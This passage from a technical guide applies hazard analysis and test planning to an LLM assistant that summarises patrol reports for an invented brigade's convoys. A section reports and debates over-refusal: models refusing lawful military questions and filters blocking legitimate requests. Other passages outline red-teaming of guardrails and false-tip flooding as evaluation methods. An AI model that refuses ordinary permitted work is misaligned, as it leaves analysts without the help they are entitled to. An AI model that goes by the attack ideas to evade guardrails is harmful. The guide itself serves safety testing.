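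Narrowing the task keeps some of the benefit. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, argue that a clearly defined scope makes it easier to ensure that a military decision aid works and less likely that people will use it in untested ways. They worry about demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, drafts plans and sends commands to a remote vehicle, all through one chat window. The brigade could replace the assistant's chat window with a form that accepts only a route and a time period. The targeting officer could then no longer ask which house the two men came from. But an analyst with an urgent question about a bridge could not use the assistant either, and might paste reports into another chatbot.

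Narrowing the data involves a similar trade-off. The Defense Standardization Program's *Demystifying GenAI mil for Standards Research* (2026) describes how staff can restrict the AI's answers to a single document, and lists as a limitation that the AI then has no information from outside that document. If the brigade kept only the last 72 hours of reports in the store, older reports could no longer cause false reassurance, but older warnings would also disappear from every search, not only from route summaries.

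Some remedies don't change the software. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, look for measures that prevent a hazard, make it less likely, reduce the chance that it causes a loss, or reduce the severity of the loss. With a language model's help, they found 10 to 15 possible measures for each hazard they examined in an app that recommends walking trails, though developers still had to judge which were worth having. In the convoy case, wider spacing between the trucks would limit the deaths from one bomb, however badly the assistant performed.

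### Guardrails from query to action

If the task still uses AI, the team can place guardrails at three points in Charnetzki and Pomales's chain from query to harm: before the query reaches the model, after the model produces an output, and before anyone acts on that output.

Access controls and input checks act before a request reaches the model. Access controls determine who can log in and which reports each person can retrieve. They work the same way however a user words a request, so they are easier to test than most guardrails. They can keep a soldier with no planning duties away from patrol records, but they can't stop a corrupt analyst whose job requires those records from misusing them. Input checks examine the request. In the convoy case, a check could convert "Route Amber" into map positions and the names of nearby villages before the search begins, which would prevent the original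 error. It could also block requests to identify unpatrolled roads.

Source citations added to the model's output let the analyst check each claim against the cited report. They are easy to add and help catch invented facts, but they do little to catch omissions, as in the convoy case, where all five citations were correct.

Language models can generate explanations that do not reflect how they reached an answer, and Probasco and colleagues cite research in which such explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. A log from the search software is more useful to the analyst than the model's explanation because it records which collections the software searched and which reports it rejected.

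Next, a separate program could check the summary against its sources, hold back unsupported claims, and raise an alert if a report from beside the route mentions digging and the summary doesn't. These output checks only help if every output passes through them. *Hazard Analysis of Military AI Systems Using STPA-Sec* (Harguess, 2025) lists outputs bypassing validation as an unsafe control action in a decision-support case study. In the brigade, this could happen if an analyst read the first lines of the summary to the commander over the radio while the check was still running.

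The last guardrails before anyone acts are an override, a fallback and a fail-safe. An override lets the analyst reject the summary and record a different judgement. A fallback is another way to do the task, such as a map search that works without the assistant. Analysts who never practise with it will be slow when they need it. A fail-safe puts the system into a less dangerous state when something goes wrong. For example, if the assistant cannot confirm that it searched every collection, it shows no summary and the convoy waits. This protects the soldiers from a false assurance but delays their supplies.

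### Why training and warnings come last

Training is quick to introduce and can help with problems that no designer foresaw. But AcqNotes' *System Safety Precedence*, a page on a reference site for defence acquisition, lists human error and staff turnover as its weaknesses. The Department of Defense advises against relying on signs, procedures and training alone when a mishap could cause death or severe injury. Training staff to "always check the sources" therefore cannot be the brigade's only protection for its convoys.

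Unlike a general caution, an alert identifies a particular problem, such as the newest reports being 17 hours old. A banner reading "AI can make mistakes" appears above every answer, so it gives the analyst no reason to check one more carefully than another.

Probasco and colleagues recommend only measures that concern people, including criteria for when a unit may use a system, qualifications for its operators and regular certification of the unit. They wrote for commanders, who can seldom redesign the software they receive. A team that meets before deployment can still redesign the software, and should try that before turning to these measures.

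### Turning two constraints into requirements

The control diagram analysis produced two constraints on the analyst, one about seeing every threat report and one about how old the reports could be. To turn these into requirements for developers, the team has to specify what the system must do, in which circumstances, and what test result counts as a pass or a fail. "The assistant shall show its sources clearly" fails this standard because two testers could disagree about what is clear.

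For the first constraint, the team might write:

- R-1: For every route request, the assistant shall list all stored reports from the requested period with a position within two kilometres of the route, including those the summary does not use. It shall list reports without a position separately.

R-1 does not mention threats because software that had to decide which reports described one could get that wrong as well. Leaving the decision to the analyst makes the list longer. Reading 40 reports at 30 seconds each would take the full twenty minutes before departure. Reading one-line extracts at five seconds each would take just over three minutes, but an extract might leave out the line about digging.

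For the second constraint, the team might write:

- R-2: Every claim in a route summary shall link to a dated report. The summary shall begin with the time of the last load and the name of any collection that the assistant did not search. If the last load was more than six hours before departure, the assistant shall withhold the summary and direct the analyst to the patrol desk.

If the brigade loads reports only once a day, at noon, the latest load is 17 hours old when a convoy leaves at five in the morning. Under the requirement, the assistant would withhold its summary before every dawn convoy. The brigade therefore needs to load reports more often, which means extra work for the data manager or money for automation.

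Negative claims are also difficult under R-2, because no single report can support the sentence "There has been no hostile activity on the route." The assistant could instead write "None of the 40 reports listed below describes hostile activity" and link to the list from R-1. Probasco and colleagues recommend a similar approach to forecasts, reporting how often unrest followed certain signs instead of stating that an uprising is 90 per cent likely.

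### What human review needs

Teams often list the analyst's check as a guardrail. For it to work, the analyst needs enough time to find an error, information that does not come from the assistant, and the authority to refuse.

The user has the least time when the commander is waiting on the radio. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research that found people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to think about, and that fluent explanations make a language model's advice more credible.

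Independent information matters because the five cited reports all came from the search that missed the sixth, so an analyst who opened all five would only become more confident. The list in R-1 helps because it uses map positions instead of wording, although it can't show a report that nobody has loaded.

An analyst has authority if they can say "I can't advise on this road yet" and the convoy will wait or take another road. If the intelligence officer treats these answers as failures, analysts will soon stop giving them.

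*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) provides some recent military evidence on over-reliance. In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each picture. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from a 2022 survey in nine countries. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed it in switching to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the survey group. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

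Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers said the adviser had been extensively tested as when they said it was still being tested. This suggests cadets consider evidence of reliability, so the brigade should show its analysts the assistant's actual test results.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds, about the same rate as the public. This figure probably overstates distrust. It is based on 516 rounds, close to the expected total of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include cadets who were right the first time and had no reason to switch.

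The low rate of over-reliance is encouraging but may not carry over to the brigade. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the advice, and in the easier rounds they could check the advice against the picture. The analyst reads the summary first and has no picture of the road. The experiment also did not test errors of omission, such as the convoy case, in which people fail to act because a system raised no alarm. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more over-reliance errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, so a better assistant could weaken the analyst's check.

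One remedy is for the assistant to follow the order of the experiment, showing the map list first, asking the analyst for a provisional judgement, and only then displaying its summary. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that people rely less heavily on AI advice if they have to decide before seeing it, and that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Asking for a judgement first would take a few more minutes, so the brigade might reserve it for advice on convoys.

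### When a guardrail creates a hazard

A guardrail can itself issue an unsafe control action. Hong and colleagues cite an output check that suppresses correct answers. When they analysed their proposed controls for the trail app, they found no procedure to ensure that anyone checked the monitoring dashboard, or kept checking it once the notifications became tiresome.

In the convoy case, suppose the report of digging comes from an informer rather than a patrol, and the analyst is not cleared to read informers' reports. The access control works correctly, the assistant leaves the report out, and the analyst tells the commander that the road is clear. The access control, meant to prevent leaks, has recreated the hazard the team was trying to remove. The assistant could instead display a notice that it has withheld a report about this route, with the name of an officer to call. The notice would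 reveal that a report exists, so the security staff would have to approve it.

A filter can do similar damage. Suppose the developers block requests about planting bombs, to stop anyone using the assistant to plan an attack. An analyst who asks where the militia has planted bombs this month gets a refusal, because the filter blocks requests by their wording, whatever their purpose.

Too many warnings can be as harmful as too few. If an alert about old reports appears on nine requests out of ten, analysts will learn to close it without reading it, even when it matters. False alarms often cause people to stop using an automated aid altogether, according to *Trusting the Tool*. The brigade could show the alert only when the age of the reports affects a convoy due to leave, but it would have to accept that some other uses get no alert.

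The team can look for these problems by adding each guardrail to the control diagram and checking it against the four kinds of unsafe control action. For a filter, the team would ask what happens if it fails to block a request, blocks a legitimate one, acts after the analyst has already read the answer, or stays on after the threat has passed. Safety, security and legal staff should all take part, because each could propose a measure that makes another's problem worse.

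### The dispute over built-in refusals

Commercial language models refuse some requests because their developers trained them to. Researchers who study military uses often regard these refusals as a defect. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing refusals from existing models reduced performance on military tasks, and recommends designing a military model from scratch.

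In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and measured how often the models refused to answer. Six models refused at least one question, and the highest refusal rate was 1.7 per cent. Terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" appeared to trigger some of the refusals. Johns and colleagues argue that even rare refusals matter because they tend to occur on questions with serious consequences, such as when a unit may use force or how it must treat detainees.

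Those refusal rates may be lower than a unit would see in practice, since the researchers reviewed the questions to exclude violent content. Many of the models are also old now. Wrong answers were much more common than refusals, with average accuracy between 81.1 and 95.4 per cent. Unlike a wrong answer, a refusal shows the analyst that it is time to use the fallback.

The first reason to keep refusals comes from the brigade's own misuse stories. A corrupt soldier or a thief with a stolen login may get past the access controls, and a built-in refusal is one more obstacle. It also works if the brigade has configured its guardrails badly.

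Much of the disagreement depends on what information is available to the model. A convoy planner may properly ask "Which roads has nobody patrolled this week?", but the same question is dangerous if it comes from a militia's informer. The model receives the question but usually not the person's duties or orders. The brigade knows these, which is a good reason to put the rule in its access controls, where the brigade can also test and change it.

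The disagreement is also about who should have authority over refusals. A refusal that the user's organisation cannot switch off gives some protection if the organisation orders something unlawful. Critics reply that governments, commanders and military lawyers should decide what a force may do, and that a supplier is not accountable to the people affected. A hazard analysis can show what each arrangement would mean for a particular task, but it cannot settle the disagreement.

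As a middle course, Johns and colleagues suggest training models to distinguish lawful requests from prohibited ones and adding a separate checker that flags doubtful outputs and passes them to a person. The brigade could inspect the checker's decisions, although the checker would make mistakes too. Whatever causes a refusal, the assistant should show plainly that it has refused and offer the fallback at once, so that the analyst doesn't spend ten minutes rewording the question.

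### Tracing each guardrail to an owner

Under MIL-STD-882E, a programme uses a hazard tracking system to record its hazards, the measures against them and the evidence that those measures work. The table below links the same items for the report assistant, starting with the user stories. All its entries are invented.

| User story | Hazard | Requirement | Guardrail | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
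| Route summary | H-1: Convoy on a road with a reported threat that the commander has not weighed | R-1: List every report within two kilometres of the route | Map index and list of unused reports | Lead developer |
| Route summary | H-1 | R-2: Link claims to dated reports and withhold the summary if the last load is too old | Hourly loading and a check on the last load | Data manager |
| Quick answer | H-2: Convoy with urgent supplies still waiting after its departure time | R-3: After a refusal or failure, open the map search within 30 seconds | Fallback search that works without the assistant | Intelligence officer |
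| Abuse: soldier in the pay of a militia | H-3: Someone without authority has a summary of patrol reports | R-4: Show patrol coverage only to staff assigned to route planning, and log each request | Access control and weekly review of the log | Security officer |

The owner of a guardrail must be able to change it. If the intelligence officer owned the map index, the officer could report a fault but not fix it. Each owner should be a post rather than a named person, so that responsibility passes to the next person when someone leaves. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where three of the *Not Oracles* authors work, recommends that units appoint a responsible AI officer to report incidents and share new information. That officer could keep the table up to date, but if the officer also owned every guardrail, the developers and the data manager would not be accountable for any of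 them.

A hazard with an empty guardrail cell in the table is a risk that someone must either reduce or knowingly accept. A guardrail with no hazard takes up analysts' time for no recorded reason, so the team should find the reason or remove the guardrail. If the supplier replaces the language model, the owners can use the table to see which requirements depended on the old one. A full row shows that the team has chosen a measure and made someone responsible for it, but only testing can show whether the measure works.

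## Turning hazards into a test plan

Testers can examine the language model by itself, the search that supplies its documents, the whole assistant, or the assistant as used by an analyst. In the invented convoy case, a trial with an analyst would show that bad advice reached the commander, but only a test of the search would show that this happened because the sixth report never reached the model. For each hazard, the team therefore has to decide where to test, what to measure and what result counts as a pass.

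### Four test levels

Charnetzki and Pomales divide testing into four levels, in which the access testers need increases from the system level to the model level. The last column of the table applies their scheme to the report assistant.

| Level | What testers examine | Typical tests | What the brigade's testers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The assistant, its guardrails and its users | User trials, trust questionnaires, attacks on the guardrails | A login and some analysts |
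| Capability | The assistant as a whole, without the user | Scoring of answers, attempts to make the assistant misbehave | A way to send many questions and record the answers |
| Component | Retrieval and generation, separately | Scoring of the retrieved reports and of how closely the answer follows them | A log of what the search retrieved for each question |
| Model | The language model, and the embedding model that turns text into numbers so the search can compare meanings | Benchmarks, model cards, prototypes | The models themselves, or their documentation |

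A benchmark is a published set of questions with a standard way of scoring the answers. A model card is a developer's short document describing a model's abilities and limits. Anyone can look up a benchmark score or read a model card, so the model level is the easiest to check superficially, but checking it thoroughly requires more access than any other level.

In red teaming, a group tries to make the system fail or be misused as an opponent would. The group attacks the guardrails at the system level and the capabilities behind them at the capability level. If a filter blocks every request for unpatrolled roads, testers learn that the filter works, but not what the assistant would do if a differently worded request got past it. To find out, they need to repeat the attack with the filter off.

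A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and retrieval is supposed to get around this limit by selecting the relevant part. Charnetzki and Pomales recommend testing at the edges of the limit. For the brigade, one such component test is to ask about a route after a week of heavy fighting, when 400 reports mention it instead of 40.

### Tests for the six scenarios

Charnetzki and Pomales match each of their six hazard scenarios to one or more levels:

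| Scenario | System | Capability | Component | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content obtained on purpose | Red-team the guardrails | Red-team resistance to malicious use | | Benchmarks and model cards on malicious content and robustness |
| Unauthorised use | Red-team the guardrails | Red-team resistance to unauthorised use | | |
| Unacceptable content from a harmless prompt | | Red-team the particular output | | Benchmarks and model cards on malicious content |
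| Poor output goes unnoticed | User trials of the guardrails that detect errors | Answer correctness and relevance | Context precision, recall and relevance; faithfulness | Benchmarks and model cards on task performance and invented facts |
| Poor output cannot be corrected | User trials of overrides, fallbacks and fail-safes | | | |
| Too much or too little reliance | User trials of reliance | | | |

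The only tests for the last two scenarios involve users, so a programme that tests its software thoroughly but never has an analyst use it learns nothing about either. Unauthorised use has no model test because the targeting officer's question about a house breaks a brigade rule, and no general benchmark includes the brigade's rules.

The brigade should fill the empty system cell for unacceptable content. A capability test would show whether the assistant names the villager who talked to the police, but only a user trial would show whether an analyst notices the name before pasting it into a briefing.

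### Testing without the vendor's help

A vendor may offer only a chat window and treat everything behind it as a trade secret. The brigade can then no longer locate a fault, but it can still run at least one test for each of the six scenarios, since each has an entry at the system or capability level.

Testers can recover part of that ability if the brigade controls the report store. They plant a report of digging, ask about the route and check whether the answer mentions the digging. If it doesn't, they paste the report into the question and ask again. If the assistant now mentions the digging, it probably failed to find the report the first time. If it still leaves the digging out, the fault is probably in how it writes the answer.

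Testers can also compare the assistant with another tool that does the same job. The Department of Defense calls this differential testing in its operational testing manual, in which testers treat disagreement between similar programs as a sign of a fault. The brigade could run each route question through both the assistant and an ordinary map search, then have an analyst read only the reports that one found and the other missed, though this would not reveal reports that both missed.

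A vendor that controls the model can replace it, and earlier test results may then no longer apply. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The brigade can check for such changes itself by asking the model the same 50 questions every Monday and investigating any sudden change in the scores.

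### Measuring retrieval and answers

Charnetzki and Pomales name six measures for the capability and component levels but give no formulas. Software toolkits calculate these measures in different ways, some of them complicated, so the test plan needs its own definitions. The definitions below require only counting claims or reports.

In the convoy case, suppose that four of the five retrieved reports bear on the safety of Route Amber and the fifth concerns the repainting of kilometre markers. The only other relevant report in the store is the one about the men digging. The assistant's answer makes four claims:

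- There has been no hostile activity on the route for nine days.
- A patrol drove the whole route on Tuesday.
- Police saw normal traffic on Wednesday.
- Contractors have repainted the kilometre markers.

A mission expert who has read every report writes a reference answer with three claims. Two match the assistant's claims about the patrol and the police. The third is that two men were digging beside the culvert last night.

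| Measure | Formula | Convoy answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer correctness | 2 × matching claims ÷ (claims in the answer + claims in the reference answer) | 2 × 2 ÷ (4 + 3) = 57% |
| Answer relevance | Claims that bear on the question ÷ claims in the answer | 3 ÷ 4 = 75% |
| Context precision | Relevant reports retrieved ÷ all reports retrieved | 4 ÷ 5 = 80% |
| Context recall | Relevant reports retrieved ÷ relevant reports in the store | 4 ÷ 5 = 80% |
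| Faithfulness | Claims that the retrieved text supports ÷ claims in the answer | 4 ÷ 4 = 100%, or 3 ÷ 4 = 75% |

The sixth measure, context relevance, resembles precision but counts sentences within the reports. If 30 of the 50 retrieved sentences concern the route's safety, context relevance is 60 per cent.

Faithfulness has two values because judges can disagree about the claim that there has been no hostile activity. A lenient judge accepts it because none of the five reports mentions any, while a strict judge rejects it because the lack of a mention doesn't establish that nothing happened. The test plan has to specify which rule to use, and the strict one suits the brigade better because this is the claim that could get people killed if it is wrong.

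Testers should calculate recall separately for reports of threats, because overall recall counts every missed report equally. In the convoy case, the search missed the report of digging, and overall recall was 80 per cent. It would have been the same if the search had instead missed the report of normal traffic, which would have been harmless. Recall for threat reports was 0 out of 1. That figure needs its own pass mark, because a good average over hundreds of quiet reports can conceal it.

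Measuring recall requires knowing which reports in the store are relevant, and the only sure way to find out is to read them all. Scoring 500 answers also takes nearly 17 hours if each answer has four claims and each claim takes 30 seconds to check. A second language model can do the scoring, but it may make the same mistakes as the first, particularly if both come from the same developer. People should score a sample themselves and check how often the second model agrees with them.

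### From hazard scenario to test case

A test case specifies the starting conditions, the input, the expected behaviour, the pass criterion and the judge. The brigade can turn the missing report into two test cases, one for the search and one for the analyst.

| Part | Search test | User test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions | A copy of the store has 40 recent reports from near Route Amber. One describes digging beside the culvert and names only the village. | The store is the same, but the summary omits the digging. A colleague plays the commander and wants advice in five minutes. |
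| Input | "Is Route Amber safe at dawn?" | The commander's question, asked over the radio |
| Expected behaviour | The assistant includes the report in the list that requirement R-1 calls for. | The analyst finds the report in that list and warns the commander. |
| Pass criterion | The report appears in all ten runs. | The analyst mentions the digging before advising on the route. |
| Judge | A program that compares report numbers | A mission expert who knows which report is missing and listens to a recording |

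The testers plant the report so that they know what the assistant should find, since it would otherwise be hard to tell a right answer from a wrong one. They run the search test ten times because a language model can respond differently to the same question, and one good run may be luck.

The team must set the pass criterion before testing starts. Otherwise, a team that sees nine successes out of ten may decide afterwards that nine is enough. In the user test, the criterion applies to one analyst and one error, so the team also needs a pass mark across all analysts and errors, such as the share of errors that analysts must catch.

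A single case shows only that the assistant can handle that village. A report might come from a patrol, a drone or the police, identify a place by route name, village name or map position, and be one, two or three days old. That gives 27 combinations. Nine well-chosen cases are enough to include every pair of these features at least once, but they could miss a fault that appears only when three features coincide, for example in a two-day-old police report that uses a village name.

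The store should also contain bad conditions. A British discussion card, *If the AI-enabled system did not work as intended*, produced with the defence laboratory Dstl, suggests worst cases that include lost connections, poisoned data and an AI that misinterprets what a person wants. For requirement R-2, the brigade might stop loading reports for 17 hours and then ask the assistant about a dawn convoy. The assistant should withhold its summary and send the analyst to the patrol desk, and it fails the test if it answers the question instead, even accurately.

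Developers should not see these cases in advance. If they know the test uses one particular village, they can add its name to a list and pass without improving the search. The Department of Defense's manual separates the data developers use to train and check a model from an independent test set that they never receive. This set must represent real operations, include examples unlike the training data and allow for erroneous inputs.

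### Errors that get past the user

Two test results together determine how often the assistant misleads someone:

share of answers that mislead = share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers that users miss

Suppose, using invented figures, that the assistant now serves several brigades, whose analysts ask it 200 questions a day. If 4 per cent of its answers are wrong, it gives 8 wrong answers a day. If analysts miss 30 per cent of those, an average of 2.4 answers a day, or 1.2 per cent of the total, mislead them. Halving either the error rate or the miss rate would halve that figure, so the team can compare the cost of a better search with the cost of a better check.

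The multiplication is correct only if the 30 per cent refers to the errors the assistant really makes, and test errors can easily be of a different kind. A question that requires the assistant to combine twenty reports is more likely to produce a mistake than a request for yesterday's patrol times. The mistake is also harder to notice, because an analyst would have to read the same twenty reports to check the answer.

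Suppose the 200 daily questions consist of 160 simple ones and 40 hard ones:

| Questions | Asked each day | Wrong answers | Share that analysts miss | Misleading answers each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 160 | 2 | 20% | 0.4 |
| Hard | 40 | 6 | 70% | 4.2 |
| All | 200 | 8 | 57.5% | 4.6 |

The assistant is still wrong 4 per cent of the time. If the testers planted errors in the same proportions as the questions, four on simple questions for every one on a hard question, they would find that analysts missed 30 per cent of them overall. They would then predict 2.4 misleading answers a day, when the true figure was 4.6.

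A better approach is to collect wrong answers from the capability tests and show those to analysts, or to do the calculation separately for each type of question. The bias can go in the opposite direction if hard questions make analysts more careful, but a team should not assume this, because analysts may ask their hardest questions when they have the least time.

### How many trials are enough

If the assistant fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, its chance of passing all *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 5 per cent and 59 trials, that is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9 per cent. So if testers run 59 trials and see no failure, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 per cent, because a system with a higher rate would pass all 59 less than one time in twenty.

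It takes 299 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, and nearly 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 per cent. In general, *n* trials without a failure rule out rates above approximately 3 ÷ *n*. At 200 questions a day, a 1 per cent failure rate means two failures a day, so the brigade needs to decide what rate it will accept before it decides how many trials to run.

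If testers want to allow for one failure and still rule out a 5 per cent failure rate, they need 93 trials instead of 59. They have to choose that plan at the start, because a team that adds trials whenever it sees a failure will eventually pass almost anything. The shorter test can also reject good systems. If a brigade requires no failures in 59 trials, it has a 45 per cent chance of rejecting an assistant that fails only 1 per cent of the time.

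The trials have to be independent. Fifty-nine rewordings of one question about one culvert are closer to a single trial than to 59, and none of them would reveal a flaw in how the system handles police messages. The trials also have to resemble real use, because the calculation applies only to the conditions tested.

User trials usually include some failures, so the result is a rate. Suppose analysts catch 42 of 60 planted errors, or 70 per cent. The simplest 95 per cent interval is 70 per cent plus or minus 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 60), which gives 58 to 82 per cent. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives about 58 to 80 per cent. Analysts might therefore miss between a fifth and just over two-fifths of errors. In the example with eight wrong answers a day, between 1.6 and 3.4 a day would get through.

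The 4 per cent error rate is uncertain too. If it came from 20 wrong answers in 500, its interval runs from 2.6 to 6.1 per cent. About one misleading answer a day gets through if both rates are at the low end of their intervals, and about five if both are at the high end. Both rates are unlikely to lie at the same extreme, but a deployment authority should see this range as well as the figure of 2.4.

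Sixty errors may also give less information than sixty independent trials would. If six analysts each see ten errors, one careless analyst can spoil ten results. A correlation of only 0.1 between results from the same analyst reduces the sample to the equivalent of about 32 independent errors and widens the interval to about 53 to 83 per cent. It would be better to have 20 analysts see three errors each, if the brigade can find that many analysts.

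### Dividing the test budget

The hazard ranking determines how the team spends its time. Hazards with a higher mission impact need a lower failure rate, which takes more trials to demonstrate. The brigade might want 300 trials without a failure for missed threat reports, but accept 59 for a fault that only delays a supply run. The team also has to consider the effort each trial takes, since a computer can run 300 search tests overnight once somebody has written them, but every user trial takes up an analyst's time.

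In user trials, testers have to trade a realistic error rate against analysts' time. If all the summaries contained errors, the analysts would soon expect them, so testers need to include sound ones. Suppose they mix 60 wrong summaries with 240 sound ones, and each takes five minutes to check. The trial needs 25 hours of analysts' time, but one summary in five contains an error, compared with one in 25 in normal work. Analysts will probably be more alert than usual, so the trial will overstate the share of errors they would normally catch. To plant 60 errors at the normal rate, testers would need 1,500 summaries and 125 hours.

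With 80 hours of staff time and unnoticed errors at the top of its list, the brigade might divide the work as follows:

- 25 hours to write 300 search tests, which then run automatically
- 25 hours of user trials with the mixed summaries, which also show whether analysts rely on the assistant too much or too little
- 16 hours for two people to attack the guardrails
- 10 hours of trials in which analysts have to override an answer or use the fallback
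- 4 hours of harmless questions that might draw out a villager's name

The last item gets four hours instead of none because its low rating might be wrong. If a villager's name turns up in the first hour, the team should raise the rating and move time from another test. Four hours without a name would be very weak evidence that the low rating is right.

### The limits of public benchmarks

A benchmark score is easy to obtain and lets a buyer compare models, but it measures a different task from the brigade's. War on the Rocks reports that on HalluLens, a benchmark for invented facts, frontier models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions. An analyst's assistant works from reports, and its most dangerous error is to leave one out. A model could do well on HalluLens even if the assistant built on it never retrieved a report containing a village name, because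 that fault would be in the search, which HalluLens doesn't test.

Benchmarks are still useful for eliminating candidates. If one of three models often invents facts in a published test, the brigade can drop it before analysts spend hours on trials. But public questions can end up in a model's training data, and a developer can tune a model to score well on them.

*Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) describes a request from the Defense Innovation Unit, the office that brings commercial technology into the US military, for a common testing system that can assess new models against mission-specific benchmarks as they come out. The system should simulate overloaded staff and failing networks, run automated attacks, and compare how people alone, AI alone and the two together perform. This comparison would show a brigade whether its analysts do better with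 the assistant than without it, which the measures of retrieval and answers cannot establish.

Companies had until 24 March 2026 to respond. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*, they also had to propose ways of writing unclassified, secret and top secret benchmarks that are hard to game and can distinguish good performance from bad. Even good benchmarks would be somewhat general. One for intelligence analysis might include missing reports but is unlikely to include this brigade's village names.

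### What US rules ask for

American policy treats developmental and operational testing separately. Binding rules govern developmental testing in general, but the Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on AI is only guidance. Besides early involvement, the department urges test teams to make sure that requirements can be tested in practice as well as in principle, and to supplement physical tests with formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system has a given property. Developers of the report assistant might prove that its access control never releases a report to someone without clearance, but they could not prove that its summaries are complete.

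The rules for operational testing of AI are firmer. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets out the general procedures, and the manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems adds to them. Under the manual, testers must base the extent of testing on risk, examine each model as part of the complete system, and evaluate how well users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Programmes must plan how to monitor the system after fielding and decide what changes would require a new test.

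Most of this would suit the report assistant, but the manual does not apply to generative AI. The department wrote it mainly for supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, and promised an update when procedures for newer types of AI had matured. In July 2026 the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of its manuals, still showed the December 2024 version with no changes. If the army buys the brigade's assistant through the normal acquisition system, the assistant therefore comes under the general instruction but not the detailed rules for AI. The brigade can still choose to follow the manual, whose requirements for independent test data and user trials need little adaptation.

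*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the U.S. Congress's annual defence authorisation act, requires the department to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models by 1 June 2027. The framework must include test procedures and levels of assessment that depend on the risk of each use. The department must then assess all its major AI systems by 1 January 2028. Because these deadlines are in statute, the board that can waive the department's own testing rules cannot waive them.

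A major system must have at least 500 users a year, support military operations or other department functions, and be connected to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. A tool used only by one brigade's twenty analysts would not qualify, even if its errors could kill people, but it probably would once the whole army used it.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, separately requires the intelligence community's chief AI officer to set testing standards in proportion to risk, with benchmarks for common uses such as machine translation and object recognition. The officer must also specify secure computing environments where agencies can test models before buying them. The standards do not bind organisations outside the intelligence community. Neither of the named uses resembles a search through patrol reports, although the list is not exhaustive.

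The White House's June 2026 memorandum sets the nearest deadline. It gave the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until about the start of October, to submit standard test methods for national security AI. White House and cyber officials then review the methods before any publication, and some may be classified. A brigade that wants to deploy its assistant in the meantime has to set its own pass marks and record the reasons for them, so that it can later compare them with the official methods.

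## Testing the analysis with opposing teams at the table

A test plan covers only the hazards on the team's list, and the people who wrote the list find it hard to see what is missing because they check it against the same understanding of the system they used to write it. In the invented brigade, everyone on the team knows that a liaison officer reads the police messages before the data manager loads them, so nobody asks what the assistant would do with a false message, even though the liaison officer cannot recognise one.

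A team can also do the analysis badly without realising it. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes an audit of a government-funded project that had spent years applying STPA to an important information system. The engineers were talented and experienced, but the project was not producing what its sponsor expected. The audit scored their work on 70 items from J3307, an STPA standard that the engineering body SAE published in March 2025. Two items did not apply. Of the rest, the engineers had fully addressed none, mostly addressed one, partly addressed ten and not addressed 57. They had used STPA's vocabulary but skipped most of its activities. Thomas and Young blame the lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training, and a plan for reviews and participation.

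The score is somewhat harsh because, as Thomas and Young acknowledge, the standard did not exist until March 2025. They also have a stake in the method, since Thomas helped to develop STPA and Young created its security version. The case still shows that able engineers can use a method's terms for years without applying the method.

An audit checks whether a team followed the method, but a team can follow every step and still miss a hazard. One way to find missed hazards is to have a second group try to defeat the system on paper. The practice comes from military war games, in which American blue teams played against enemy red teams, as CSET describes in *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*.

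### Accidents and attacks from the same flaw

Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, introduced STPA-Sec, a security version of STPA for teams of security, operations and subject experts. They wanted analysts to pay less attention to the threat and more to the weakness in the system that lets a threat cause a loss. The early steps are the same as in ordinary STPA, but in the last step the team asks how someone could cause an unsafe control action on purpose, as well as how it could happen by accident.

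The same design flaw often underlies both kinds of cause. In the invented brigade, requirement R-1 has the assistant list every report from within two kilometres of a route. After a week of heavy fighting, the list might contain 400 reports. An analyst who skimmed each one in five seconds would need 33 minutes, but has only 20. A militia could create the same problem by sending the police hundreds of false tips. Grouping reports of the same event and listing those nearest the route first would help the analyst in both cases.

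Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) argue that malicious intent is the main difference between an accident and an attack, and that removing the underlying flaw may prevent both (*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, slides from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute). Preventing the attack is less certain, because attackers adapt. If developers start grouping reports, the pattern of heavy fighting won't change in response, but a militia can vary its stories until the software treats each one as a separate event.

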